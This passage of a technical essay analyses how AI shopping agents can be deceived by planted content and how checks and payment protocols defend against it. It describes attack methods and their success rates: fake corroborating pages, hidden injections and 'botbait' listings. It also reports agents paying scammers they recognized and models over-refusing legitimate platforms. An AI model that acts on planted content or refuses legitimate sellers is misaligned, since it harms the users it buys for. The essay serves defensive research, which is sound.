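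The cost falls on small makers whose products no catalog lists. They would trigger a question every time, however honest they are.

### How many false quotes a median can absorb

Suppose the five shops quote $99, $185, $189, $189 and $192. The median is $189, so the threshold is 0.7 × $189, or about $132, and the program asks the user about C. The mean would have been $170.80, which one shop has already pulled down by about $18. More false quotes have the following effect:

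| False quotes of $99 | The five quotes | Median | Mean | Does C at $99 pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99, 185, 189, 189, 192 | $189 | $170.80 | No |
| Two | 99, 99, 185, 189, 192 | $185 | $152.80 | No |
| Three | 99, 99, 99, 189, 192 | $99 | $135.60 | Yes |

In general, suppose *f* of *n* quotes are false, where *n* is odd and *f* < *n*/2. The median then lies between the lowest and highest true quotes, whatever the false quotes are. At least (*n* + 1)/2 quotes are at or below the median, and there are too few false quotes to fill all of those places, so at least one true quote is at or below the median. By the same argument, at least one true quote is at or above it. Clark and Wilson's certifier needs this kind of statement because it covers every possible input.

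Liars with a majority can also raise the threshold. Three false quotes of $400 would raise it to $280, and the program would then ask the user about the honest listing A. A competitor might want that result.

The check catches only sellers who use a very low price as bait. The quotes show what Model M costs, but not whether C's seller is shipping one. If the seller drops the $65 fee and lists the counterfeit at $164 from the start, the price is only 13% below the median and passes any sensible threshold.

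A failed check also proves little, because shops hold sales. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of listings for Model M are counterfeit and half of these are priced below the threshold, while 3% of honest listings are also that cheap because of a clearance. Out of 10,000 listings, the check would flag 100 counterfeits and 294 real bargains. About three out of four flagged listings would be honest. If `price_check` refused them all, users would miss most of the best deals, so it asks the user instead.

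If buyers at other shops rate Model M at 4.6, the program could use that figure for both A and C, so C's invented 4.9 would have no effect. But A and C would then tie, and a planner that breaks ties by price would pick C. The program should therefore run the price check before it uses price to choose between listings.

The median's guarantee also depends on the sources being independent. Five shops that copy their prices from one supplier's feed count as one source, because one error in the feed would produce five false quotes. CaMeL's labels don't reveal this, since they record which site supplied a value but not where that site got it. Some shared origins are reliable. Two honest shops may both charge $189 because the maker recommends that price, and the maker is a good source for it. But other shared origins could be wrong or dishonest, so a designer should choose shops with separate owners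 and separate stock.

### Combining answers in words

Prices from several sources are easy to combine because code can sort numbers. Many checks instead return text, such as which company makes a product or whether users report a fault, which is harder to combine. Researchers have studied this problem for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches documents and a language model answers from them.

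*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes RobustRAG, a system in which the model answers the question separately for each document, or each small group of documents, so a malicious document can affect only one of the answers. The system then combines the answers in a way that limits how much each one counts.

If the question has a fixed list of possible answers, the system takes a majority vote among the documents. An attacker cannot change the result if the leading answer among the honest documents is ahead of the next by more votes than there are malicious documents. Suppose ten pages tell the agent which company makes Model M, and the attacker wrote two of them. If seven honest pages name the right company and one names another, the lead is six and the answer is safe. If the honest pages split five to three, the lead is only two, and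 the attacker can force a tie.

Free-text answers are harder to count because the same answer can be worded differently, as with "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Everest". RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, drops those found in few answers, and has the model write a final answer from the rest. It counts each keyword at most once per answer, so a page that repeats "genuine" fifty times adds only one to that word's count.

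Xiang and colleagues measured certified accuracy, the share of questions that RobustRAG answers correctly whatever the attacker writes. With one malicious document among ten, it was 69% to 71% on multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% on questions with short free-text answers. Without an attack, RobustRAG answered 53% to 71% of the free-text questions correctly. The guarantee did not cover between about a third and somewhat more than half of those correct answers, depending on the model, the way of combining answers and the set of questions. Accuracy under actual attacks was much higher than certified accuracy, and attackers got their chosen answer in at most 15% of cases. RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as an ordinary system.

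Certified accuracy falls to zero when five of the ten documents are malicious. Schlichtkrull says the method works as long as *k′* < *k*, which overstates its robustness. Xiang and colleagues say the problem is solvable only if useful honest documents outnumber malicious ones. *Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) states more strongly that no method can guarantee a right answer against a corrupt majority without external ground truth. In online shopping, this could be the maker's list of dealers or an offer the seller has cryptographically signed.

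Later methods combine the answers differently but have the same limit. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also gets one answer per document. A second model then marks each pair of answers that contradict each other, and the program keeps the largest set of documents with no contradictions among them. If two sets are equally large, it keeps the one whose documents the search engine ranked higher. Shen and colleagues prove that if the second model never errs, the program keeps exactly the honest documents whenever *k′* < *k*/2.

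When the second model is imperfect, their theorem applies only if at most a fifth of the documents are malicious. The probability of letting in a malicious document then shrinks exponentially as *k* grows, provided that the error rates are low enough. One condition is that the probability of the model wrongly labeling two honest answers as contradictory is below μ/*m*, where *m* is the number of honest documents and μ is less than ½. With eight honest documents out of ten, that means less than about 6%. The model they used is about 91% accurate overall on ordinary test pairs, which does not show that it meets the condition, and the condition gets stricter as the number of documents grows. The proof supports the general approach better than it supports a system that reads ten pages.

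Their measurements are more encouraging. With GPT-4o-mini and an injection in the top-ranked of ten documents, accuracy on one set of questions fell from 66% to 59.6%, while the accuracy of a system with no defense fell from 66.6% to 31.2%. Shen and colleagues report similar trends for documents that make false claims instead of containing injections.

Shen and colleagues also disagree with Xiang and colleagues about search rankings. They use rank as a sign of reliability because search engines have spent two decades fighting manipulation, while Xiang and colleagues ignore it because an attacker can influence it. Ignoring rank seems right for shopping, because sellers can pay for the top place, or get it for free by inventing the lowest price when results are sorted by price.

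Two methods combine numerical representations of the texts instead of counting answers. *PRA-RAG* (2026) samples groups of three from eight retrieved texts and computes a combined representation that is meant to resist outliers. Its experiments poison one of the eight texts by default (20%, rounded down). *RAGSentinel* (2026) filters out texts that lie far from the consensus, and it kept the attack success rate low with one poisoned text among 8 to 18. Without an attack, its accuracy in one setting was 82%, the same as an undefended system's. Both papers add to the evidence that a system can tolerate one false text among several, which is a much easier situation than a search for an obscure product.

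If a seller invents a brand, the only pages that mention it will be the seller's. RobustRAG lets a model answer "I don't know" when a document has nothing useful, and doesn't count those answers. So if a search returns seven honest but irrelevant pages and three from the seller, the seller wins the vote three to none. Naming the sources in advance helps, because the program then has a reason to stop if a trusted catalog doesn't list the product.

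### Attacks by content

Counting answers works when the sources address the same question. Otherwise something has to weigh the evidence, and Schlichtkrull argues that agents should use methods from automated fact-checking for this. He defines an attack by content as the subversion of an agent through malicious data instead of malicious instructions. The data may be false or biased, leave out important details, or rest on bad reasoning. He distinguishes this from ordinary prompt injection with two versions of a ticket seller's message. The first is prompt injection because it instructs the agent to ignore cheaper competitors. The second promises a 90% refund, which is only information and is harmful only if the seller is lying.

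His proposed defense has five steps. A fixed plan can carry out all of them, although he had agents in mind that read and reason as they go:

| Step | What Schlichtkrull proposes | Equivalent in the headphones plan |
|---|---|---|
| Claim prioritization | Spend effort on claims where the stakes are high and the truth is uncertain | The audit, which finds the fields that decide the purchase |
| Evidence retrieval | Look for documents that support or refute the claim | The quotes from five named shops |
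| Source criticism | Judge whether the source deserves trust | The user's trusted sites and accepted sellers |
| Veracity analysis | Decide whether to believe the claim, including when evidence is missing or conflicts | The median, the threshold and the minimum number of quotes |
| Communication of findings | Explain the decision to the user | The question before payment |

Schlichtkrull suggests collecting evidence about a publisher's record as part of source criticism. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026), a survey, describes a group of defenses that estimate whether retrieved evidence is trustworthy, not just relevant. Schlichtkrull also recommends databases of past fact-checks, since misleading claims tend to be repeated. For shopping, a list of reported scam sites would serve the same purpose, though it would miss a scam shop that opened last week.

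He tested the idea on 19 models with 60 invented scenarios, ten each on charity, finance, healthcare, law, politics and useless products. Claude Opus 4 drafted the scenarios and he edited them. In each one, the model received a user's task and a misleading text, such as an investment scheme claiming monthly returns of 8% to 12%, and had to answer yes or no to whether it should pass the text on to the user. In other runs, the prompt also contained a sentence refuting the text, a warning about its source, or both.

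| Added to the prompt | Lowest share of items passed on | Highest share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.7% (Claude Sonnet 4) | 98.3% (three models) |
| Fact-check | 3.3% (Llama 3.1 8B) | 76.7% (Command R+) |
| Source warning | 0% (three Llama models) | 50.0% (Gemma 3 27B) |
| Both | 0% (eight models) | 31.7% (Command R+) |

Without help, the models relayed 88.6% of the items on average, and 98.2% of those about useless products. The results with help are weaker support for fact-checking than they appear, because the models did not find any of the evidence. Schlichtkrull wrote a correct refutation and a correct warning for every scenario and put them in the prompt, under a line that began with "However". The experiment therefore tests only the veracity-analysis step, and shows that most models will drop a claim when given a reason to. He reports that the best automated fact-checkers get only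 60% to 65% of real-world claims right, so a working system would often supply a wrong verdict or none at all.

The experiment also included no true items. A model that answered "no" to everything would have scored a perfect 0%, so some of the improvement may come from models becoming more suspicious in general. A shopping agent that reacts this way would also reject honest sellers.

For all 19 models, the share of items passed on fell further with the source warning than with the fact-check. The researcher wrote both texts himself, so the warnings may have been blunter, but the result suggests that evidence about a seller may persuade a model more than evidence about the product.

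Schlichtkrull also found scams that only careless readers fall for. On eBay, some sellers have posted fake listings for a scarce graphics card that warn human buyers away in the description, in the hope that automated buyers will read only the title and the price. He calls these "botbait". The original headphones plan would buy from such a listing. A plan that can reject listings based on their descriptions would avoid it, as long as the agent recognizes the warning.

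### Agents that search for themselves

A newer experiment comes closer to real use. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a search tool and 44 questions about products and services in health, finance, law and consumer technology. The tool returned real results, except that the researchers replaced one or three of the ten results for the main question with pages promoting an attacker's product. The models could search again before answering. An attack succeeded if the final answer recommended the product.

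Attacks succeeded in 0% of cases against Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.8% against GPT-5.4-mini and 31.4% against Gemini 3 Flash. So some models can resist planted evidence without being handed a refutation, and the choice of model matters more than anything else in the experiment. The kind of attack also matters:

| What the attacker planted | Average success across 13 models |
|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in a page's code | 0.3% |
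| Invented facts hidden in a page's code | 2.4% |
| A search summary that doesn't match its page | 1.2% |
| One page posing as an institution | 14.2% |
| Three pages of different kinds that agree | 24.8% |
| Three pages that cite one another | 37.2% |

Injected instructions were the weakest attack, and the appearance of independent agreement was one of the strongest. Against Gemini 3 Flash, three pages making the same false claim succeeded 72.7% of the time, even though the other seven results were genuine. The success rate rose with the number of sources that looked distinct, but not when the same source appeared several times, and it hardly depended on where the pages ranked. The models seem to discount obvious copies but not copies that look like separate sources. A model that weighs evidence without a fixed rule therefore has the same problem as a median over shops with a common owner,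 except that the share of false values needed to corrupt a median is known.

Standard instructions to examine and cross-check sources reduced the attacks but did not stop them. When Chen and colleagues had the agents decide which add-on software to install, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 accepted fabricated add-ons in 17 of 18 cases when several pages endorsed them. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model with the perfect record on products, rejected a legitimate platform in 8 of 10 cases with no attack.

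A model can also fail to use contrary evidence because its tools don't deliver it. Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, put two photographs of rhinoceroses on a disk image, along with a note saying an automated analysis had identified them as triceratops. They asked a small open model whether the disk held any pictures classified as rhinos. It answered no and repeated the note's explanation. The photographs would have refuted the note, but the model could not look at them because the software passed it every file as text. This was a single run, and the note combined the false claim with an instruction to disregard the rhinoceros label.

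Breitinger and colleagues recommend cross-checking with a tool or other evidence where human review would not reveal the problem. They also cite work in which comments claiming that someone had already audited the code did not significantly sway eight code-review models. Models can resist some false claims, but a shopping plan may not retrieve the evidence they need. If `read_fields` returns only a title, a seller, a price and a rating, neither a model nor ordinary code can detect that the photographs on listing C show a different pair of headphones.

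## Confirming the seller and the final terms before payment

The headphones plan picks listing C from a few fields on a results page, but the user loses nothing until `pay(cart)` runs. By then the shop has had to put a particular item in the cart, calculate the full charge and set the terms of sale, which commits it to more than a listing does. The payment call is therefore the plan's last chance to catch a false claim before the user loses money.

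### Four comparisons at the checkout

The plan should read the checkout page and compare it with two things that the seller can no longer change: the user's request, and the values saved in `best` when the plan chose the listing. Ordinary code can do this:

```
def confirm(item, checkout, user):
    if checkout.seller != item.seller:
        return deny("seller changed since the listing")
    if checkout.lines != [(item.product_id, item.condition, 1)]:
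        return deny("cart differs from the chosen item")
    if checkout.total > user.limit:
        return deny("over the limit")
    if checkout.total > item.price * (1 + user.tax_rate) + user.delivery_cap:
        return ask("charge above the listed price")
    if checkout.return_days is None or checkout.return_days < user.return_days:
        return ask("return terms missing or too short")
    return allow()
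```

`read_fields` now also has to return the item's condition. Every `user` value comes from the request or the user's settings, so no page can alter it.

The agent checks the seller first because the other terms are only as reliable as the party that promises them. The source rules already make the agent ask about any account that is not on the user's list, and `confirm` also requires the account to be the one that owned the listing. The payee's name can't replace this check, because if a marketplace takes the payment, the payee is the same for A, B and C. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan et al., 2026), a benchmark of merchant websites, notes that some brands advertise on one domain and hand the sale to a separately operated booking or ordering site. A plan for such a shop needs both names in advance, or it will block honest orders.

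The cart check catches an identifier that leads to a refurbished version, and any warranty or second pair the shop has added. It compares identifiers rather than titles because the seller writes the titles.

The total is harder, because an honest charge often differs from the listed price. The $200 limit passes C's $164. A rule that the charge must equal the listed $99 stops it, but it also stops every order to which a shop adds sales tax. `confirm` allows for tax and a reasonable delivery fee. Here is how the rules compare if an honest shop adds 8% tax to A and B, and the user accepts up to $15 for delivery:

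| Order | Listed | Charged | At most $200 | Equal to listed price | Listed price plus tax and $15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $189 | $204.12 | Stops it | Stops it | Passes it |
| B | $149 | $160.92 | Passes it | Stops it | Passes it |
| C | $99 | $164.00 | Passes it | Stops it | Asks the user |

B and C cost nearly the same, so no cap on the total can separate them. For the first row, the planner should settle with the user whether "under $200" includes tax before the agent opens a shop's page, because A is no longer a valid answer if it does.

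A seller who lists C at $164 from the start passes both this rule and the price check against other shops. If the plan ranks by price, the comparison then at least uses the true cost.

Return terms matter because the user can only find out whether the headphones are genuine after they arrive. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues count return terms as settled only if the shop states the deadline, the fee, the exceptions and the refund method for the selected item before the buyer commits. "Returns within 30 days, exceptions apply" does not meet this standard, even though a program can easily extract the 30. `return_days` checks only the deadline, and a fuller test would compare all four terms. A seller who plans to disappear can still promise generous returns, so the plan should also prefer a payment method that lets the user dispute a charge.

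None of these comparisons stops a dishonest operator from showing one total to `confirm` and then charging another. `pay` should therefore take the confirmed seller and total as arguments, and a party other than the shop should enforce them.

### How often shops settle these terms

De Valois-Franklin and colleagues tested whether merchants publish enough for an agent to decide a purchase. They set one shopping task for each of four large consumer brands, with a strict budget and a refund or cancellation condition. Each task had seven criteria, including the item, the full total, the cancellation or return terms and the company responsible. No merchant published enough to settle all seven.

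| Merchant | Criteria settled | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 6 of 7 | One policy page allows free cancellation within 24 hours, another says part of the fare is not refundable |
| Resort | 6 of 7 | The nightly rate includes a mandatory charge but the page is silent on tax |
| Subscription with hardware | 3 of 7 | Among others, the hardware price, shipping and tax appear only in an order flow closed to automated visitors |
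| Hotel | 5 of 7 | A mandatory fee appears for some dates only, and cancellation terms arrive with the confirmation |

A larger test covered 330 merchants with online stores, nearly all of them retailers. The task was to buy one item for delivery to a New York address, with a budget of the displayed price plus 25%. (The same margin would have caught C, whose $164 is well above $123.75.) Fixed rules, with no language model, judged the pages. When a plain web client that identified itself as a bot fetched the pages, the rules could determine the full total at only 18 merchants. They recorded a failure at 178, 137 over tax and 41 over shipping. At the rest, the client could not read the page or the rules could not decide.

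The count of 18 is probably too low. The rules treat a total as open whenever a page mentions tax without a rate, even though an agent could look up the rate. An AI model that audited 192 of the rules' verdicts on price, delivery and return terms agreed with only 57% of the failures. The four detailed assessments also rest on one visit each, and an AI assistant that had helped write the criteria judged them.

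Still, the broad pattern fits the way American shops usually work. The researchers stopped before checkout, where shops normally add tax and delivery. A plan that required a final total from the listing would reject most of these merchants, so the plan should check the total on the checkout page, before committing to pay.

The four assessments also found contradictions at three of the merchants, such as a headline starting price below every price offered. These are well-known brands, so a mismatch between two prices on a site is weak evidence of fraud. `confirm` therefore asks about a high charge instead of refusing it.

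Access is another obstacle. In a separate test of 555 merchant sites, both of the researchers' declared bots failed to read 105 home pages, including those of 29% of the retailers. None of the four merchants in the detailed test offered a signed record of the displayed terms before purchase, so the agent's own record was the only evidence of them.

### How the Agent Payments Protocol binds an order

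A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved a message and that nobody has altered it since. In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which applies signatures to purchases made by agents. According to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, work to standardize AP2 continues at the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the current specification, defines five roles. The shopping agent assembles the order, the merchant supplies it, the credential provider holds the user's payment details, and the merchant's payment processor makes the charge. The fifth role, the trusted surface, is a screen where the user gives approval, and it runs entirely on ordinary code. Other roles may use language models, but ordinary code must perform every verification.

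A signed Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the agent may place this order, and a signed Payment Mandate shows the credential provider and the processor that the agent may pay for it. Both contain a hash of the merchant's signed order, a short fingerprint that changes if even one digit of the total changes.

| Stage | User present | User absent |
|---|---|---|
| Before shopping | Nobody signs anything | The user signs limits for the order and the payment, which also name the agent's key |
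| At checkout | The merchant signs the order | The merchant signs the order |
| Approval | The user signs both mandates for that exact order | The agent signs both mandates, and the verifiers compare them with the user's limits |
| Afterwards | The processor signs a payment receipt, and the merchant signs an order receipt | The same |

In one variant in AP2's *Flow Examples*, the company that provides the agent signs the user's approval with its own key, in place of the user's signature. A verifier then knows that the company vouches for the approval, which is weaker evidence that the user gave it than the user's own signature would be.

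When the user is absent, the safeguards are mainly the signed limits. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines limits on which merchants are allowed and on which item identifiers are acceptable, and in what quantities. The quantities in the order must match exactly, so an extra warranty listed as an item would break the limit. AP2's *Payment Mandate* adds limits on the payee, amount, payment method and date. Neither page defines a limit for return terms or an item's condition, though the specification lets designers add other kinds of limits.

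The example in AP2's *Payment Mandate* happens to cap the payment at 20,000 cents, the same $200 limit as in the headphones request, so C's charge of 16,400 cents passes. A cap of 9,900 cents would block the charge, but the user signs the limits before the agent has read any listing and found the $99 price. When the user is absent, the mandate can therefore enforce the budget, but only the plan can compare the charge with the listed price. Designers should also test the units. The specification defines amounts as whole cents, yet one of its examples sets a maximum of 100.50, and a verifier that read 20,000 as dollars would raise the limit a hundredfold.

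The merchant compares the order with the user's list of allowed items. The credential provider, and the payment network where one takes part, check the payee and the amount, but they receive only the order's hash. If the merchant is dishonest, no honest party except the user's own agent compares the order with the list before the money moves. A table in the *AP2 Mandates Extension* (2026) of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a checkout standard that can carry AP2 mandates, shows the same division, with the checkout mandate protecting the business and the payment mandate protecting the funds. The agent's interpreter therefore has to run `confirm` on the signed order itself before it signs a mandate or asks the user to sign one.

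In AP2, the merchant or the credential provider can also bring an absent user back by returning an error that requires the user to approve the final order. A dishonest merchant has no reason to do this, so protection against one has to come from the credential provider.

In a later dispute, a verifier recomputes the order's hash, checks both mandates and matches each receipt to its mandate. If every step succeeds, AP2 treats the documents as evidence of what the user and each role saw. An absent user saw the limits but not the order. The specification leaves others to decide how long the parties must keep the documents and who wins the dispute.

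### A signed cart for listing C

Suppose that the seller of C runs its own shop and supports AP2. The order it signs might contain this:

```
merchant:       Model M Direct, https://modelm-direct.example
item:           MM-100, "Model M headphones, new", quantity 1, $99.00
handling:       $65.00
total:          $164.00
return policy:  30-day returns
```

The signature is valid and the hash matches. The total is within the $200 limit, and the item is acceptable if the user's list includes MM-100, a number the seller can copy from the real manufacturer. If the user's limits name no merchants, or the user has approved this one, the payment goes through.

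The signed cart does fix some things. The seller cannot add another fee after approval, swap the item or deny having described it as new. If a counterfeit arrives, the user can prove what the seller promised and needs to prove only what was in the box. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues put this well when they write that a merchant's signature gives "non-repudiation and not truth". They sort the evidence by what each piece can support, and applied to C it looks like this:

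| Evidence | What it can prove about C | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own log | The agent reports having seen a price of $99 | Whether the page really showed it |
| The signed order | The seller offered "Model M, new" for $164 with returns | Whether the headphones are genuine |
| A copy of the page made by an independent witness | The page showed a rating of 4.9 at a certain time | Whether the reviews are real |
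| The processor's record | Who received $164, and when | What the user received for it |
| The carrier's scan | A parcel arrived | What was inside |

The signed order leaves out the most important false claim, the 4.9 rating that made the plan choose C. The example order in AP2's *Checkout Mandate* has no field for a rating, and shops have little reason to add one. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues make the general point that these protocols have the transaction signed but not the decision behind it. To keep evidence of the decision, an agent has to save the pages it compared, and that copy is only the agent's own account of what they showed.

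The "30-day returns" promise uses the wording of AP2's example. It doesn't specify any fee, exceptions or refund method, so it would not count as settled in the merchant benchmark even though the merchant signed it.

The user is somewhat better protected on an honest marketplace. If the marketplace acts as the merchant, it signs the order, and AP2's documentation describes that signature as a signal that the signer will fulfill the order. The user then has a promise from a company that expects to stay in business. But AP2's merchant record holds only an identifier, a name and an optional website, so a user who allows the marketplace allows every seller on it, and the plan still needs a check on the seller's account.

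### Domain certificates and business registration

Browsers accept a website's certificate as proof that they have reached the domain in the address bar over an encrypted connection. Before issuing an ordinary certificate, a certificate authority checks that the applicant controls the domain. Anyone can register `modelm-direct.example` and get a certificate for it, often free and within minutes. An agent can therefore use the certificate to confirm that it has reached that domain, but not that the domain's owner makes headphones.

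The signed cart has the same weakness. Under UCP, verifiers look up signing keys at a fixed address on each business's site, so a valid signature shows that whoever controls the domain signed the order. In UCP's description of the signature as proof that the price and items are "authentic", "authentic" can only mean that they came from that business.

Some certificates also name a legal entity that the issuer has checked. AP2 requires something similar when a separate company initiates the payment from the user's bank, identifying that company by its legal name and by a domain secured with a qualified certificate under European Union rules. Merchants don't have to provide either, so the strongest identity evidence in the protocol covers a payment company rather than the shop that wrote the listing.

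An entry in a company register shows that a legal entity with a certain name exists, but not that it runs the website, because a scammer can copy a real company's name and registration number onto a page. A properly registered company can also sell counterfeits. Registration is most useful after a purchase goes wrong, when the user needs somebody to complain about or sue.

These checks are much stronger when the agent can compare their results with an authoritative list. For example, if the manufacturer publishes its dealers' domains, a certificate lets the agent confirm that it has reached one of them. The agent should fetch the list from an address in the planner's catalog, since a link on the seller's page could lead to a false list.

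### How the Agentic Commerce Protocol limits a payment

The Agentic Commerce Protocol takes a simpler approach. The agent opens a checkout session with a merchant, and every response from the merchant includes the current cart, with its items, totals and delivery options. The agent then pays with a token that has an allowance. Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* defines the allowance by a maximum amount, a currency, a merchant, a checkout session and an expiry time. Stripe, a payment company, lists a version dated 17 April 2026 as the latest.

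OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* explains that the token works only once and within these limits. If the agent sets the maximum at C's listed price of $99, the $164 charge fails, but if it copies the user's $200 budget or the seller's total, the charge succeeds. The plan should therefore calculate the maximum itself, as `confirm` does, from the listed price plus the allowances for tax and delivery.

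The Agentic Commerce Protocol's allowance specifies a session but not the contents of its cart. A seller could replace a new pair of headphones with a refurbished one in the same session, and the token would still be valid if the total didn't rise. Under AP2, the swap would change the order's hash, so the approval would no longer match. An agent that uses the Agentic Commerce Protocol should therefore check the items again in the merchant's last response before it releases the token.

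The protocol probably also leaves less evidence for a dispute. xpay's *ACP — Agentic Commerce Protocol*, documentation from a payments vendor, notes that the specification has no request signing, so each platform must determine itself whether a call came from the agent it names. A user who complained about C could cite records from the platform, merchant and processor, but not a signed order. OpenAI's specification leaves refunds and disputed charges to the merchant and its payment processor, which is a poor arrangement if the merchant lied.

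Neither protocol is common yet. Lumar, which sells website analysis, reports that OpenAI ended Instant Checkout, its purchasing feature in ChatGPT, in March 2026 after about five months, with roughly 30 merchants. In the test of 555 merchant sites, the researchers could check 429 for a UCP profile, and only 28 had published one. A plan for today's web has to include its own checks of ordinary checkout pages and treat a signed offer as extra evidence when one is available.

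### Weaknesses in the security analyses

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection and treats every model as a potential attacker. Most of the threats it covers involve someone reusing or altering a mandate, such as a thief who attaches a stolen payment approval to a different order. The hashes and keys protect well against these threats.

The entry that most closely matches listing C is "Manipulated Discovery", in which an injection makes the agent choose a malicious product or a bad deal. AP2 answers that the merchant's signature protects the integrity of the offer and that the user's limits strictly bound the loss. The signature doesn't help if the merchant invented the offer. The limits do bound the loss, but in the headphones example the bound is $200 and the user loses $164 to C.

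The bound also depends on the agent not paying twice. Under AP2, the agent should not sign a new order under the same limits until it has a receipt rejecting the previous one. But the model-driven part of the agent has to follow this rule, and AP2 treats that part as a possible attacker. Payment companies may reject duplicates but don't have to. A fixed plan prevents a second payment if the interpreter holds the signing key and the program contains one payment call outside any loop. A plan that retries is riskier because the shop's message "payment failed, please try again" may be false, so it should retry only after the payment processor issues a receipt rejecting the first payment.

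The credential provider is the best independent check on the payee and the amount. However, AP2's *Privacy and Security*, an older page, says the provider may have no direct relationship with the merchant and has to rely on the shopping agent. If a seller's page has misled the agent about who the merchant is, the provider could make the same mistake.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Secure Use of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)* describes the protocol's mandates as "non-repudiable proof of intent". But a user who signed an order for C intended to buy genuine headphones, and the signature proves only that they approved the seller's description. For blockchain payments between agents, De Valois-Franklin and colleagues cite a review that lists weak links to the user's intent and limited accountability among the open problems.

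### Approving a tool and approving exact arguments

User approval is the last safeguard in all of these designs, and its strength depends largely on what the user approves. Dongol shows this with two small agents that reply to email for a user called Alice. In the first, Tool Approval, Alice reads and approves a proposed reply, but her approval permits the next message whatever it contains. An injection that acts just after her approval can send her private data to the attacker. This also uses up the approval, so her own reply never goes out.

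In the other agent, Call Approval, Alice approves the exact text, so an injected message can go out only if it is identical to the one she approved. Dongol proves that this agent is secure against an attacker who sees the messages but not against one who can also observe when they are sent. The injected message goes out a step early only if the private data equals Alice's reply, so an attacker who notices an early message learns that the two are equal.

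A payment call can leave the final terms to the shop or state them exactly. If the user approves `pay(cart)`, the approval covers whatever total the shop fills in. If the user approves a payment of $164 to a named account for item MM-100, the approval covers only that payment. AP2 works the second way when the user is present, because the user's signature covers the hash of the order. Limits signed in advance and the allowances of the Agentic Commerce Protocol fall in between, since they permit any charge within a range.

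Exact approval guarantees that the agent does what the user saw on the screen, but not that the information there was true. If the screen shows "Model M headphones, new, $164" and the user accepts, the seller of C has a valid approval for a counterfeit. The user was best placed to notice the problem, but the screen showed no sign of it.

People are also poor at changing their minds just before payment. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues cite research which found that human buyers buy more and choose more expensive items when fees are revealed late, and that those drawn in by a low starting price usually stick with their choice after seeing the total. A user who has waited for an agent to find headphones is likely to accept a $65 fee they would have rejected at the start.

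The approval screen should therefore show what the plan compared and what it couldn't check, along with an alternative:

```
Listed price      $99
Charge            $164, including a $65 handling fee
Seller            Marketplace account opened 3 weeks ago, not on your list
Not checked       Whether the headphones are genuine
Next best choice  $189, from a seller on your list
```

Ordinary code can fill in every line from labeled values, although the account's age would need one more field from the marketplace. The screen omits the listing's title because the seller writes it, and a seller who knew that the agent would copy it there could call the product "Model M (authenticity verified)".

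## Keeping the ability to notice a scam when the planner cannot see the page

The approval screen gives the user a last chance to become suspicious, but it shows only what the agent collected under the plan. A person who opened listing C might notice other warning signs, such as the wrong photographs or a request for payment by bank transfer. The planner can't see these signs because it finished before the agent opened the shop, and the quarantined model returns only the fields specified in the plan.

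Isolation can also hide the useful clues and leave the misleading ones visible. On sites without labels, UCM has a model choose which parts of a page to mask. Nikolić and colleagues instruct this model to mask photographs uploaded by users but leave the platform's own average scores visible. An agent looking at listing C would therefore see the 4.9 but not the photographs. This makes sense against prompt injection, because nobody can write an instruction into an average, but it makes false claims harder to notice.

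### ScamWorld

How much protection is lost by hiding the page from the planner depends on how often agents notice scams when they can see the page. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *ScamWorld* on 363 rebuilt scam websites and 53 legitimate ones. They started from about 88,000 web addresses that victims, watchdogs and authorities had reported as scams, recovered what pages they could, and chose sites covering 16 scenarios, 38 kinds of fraud and 26 languages. Many recovered copies lacked a checkout, so the researchers built the missing steps.

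Many real scams show no sign of fraud until the goods fail to arrive. To make the test fair, the researchers made sure that every scam site shows at least one sign of the scam before the final action. One rental site, for example, asks for a $150 deposit to a private owner and states that it doesn't count toward the rent. About half the sites already had such a sign, at least in part, and the researchers added one to the rest.

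Wu and colleagues tested ordinary observe-and-act agents. At each step, the model saw a screenshot, the web address and a list of the page's text and controls. Its instructions were short and neutral, and it had up to 60 actions to carry out a request such as buying an item or booking a rental. They counted an agent as deceived if it took the final action, such as paying, whatever it said afterwards. They counted a scam as detected if the agent refrained from that action and warned the user. In a separate experiment, they asked the same agents whether each site was legitimate or a scam.

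| Model | Deceived | Detected | Recognized the scam when asked | Called a legitimate site a scam when asked | Completed tasks on legitimate sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11% | 79% | 96% | 0% | 94% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18% | 79% | 88% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 18% | 81% | 100% | 9% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 76% | 99% | 8% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26% | 72% | 99% | 2% | 96% |
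| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35% | 65% | 98% | 6% | 100% |

Across all six models, agents detected 75% of scams during tasks and recognized 97% when asked. They also recognized 95% of the sites that had deceived them. In the three models tested this way, deception fell by 24 percentage points when the user's request included a sentence saying that some websites may be scams and to check before paying. On payment tasks, deception fell from 34% to 2%. The same three models completed 3 points fewer tasks on legitimate sites. Most of the failures therefore seem to come from agents that could recognize the scam but were focused on the task.

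The agents relied mainly on the content of the pages. Hiding the web address changed the results very little, and only 3.2% of the replies that flagged a site cited the address alone. In the 1,700 detected cases, 927 agents stopped without navigating, and only 88 opened a page of terms, reviews, contacts or company information. When the researchers allowed two of the models to consult other websites, neither did so in 100 attempts.

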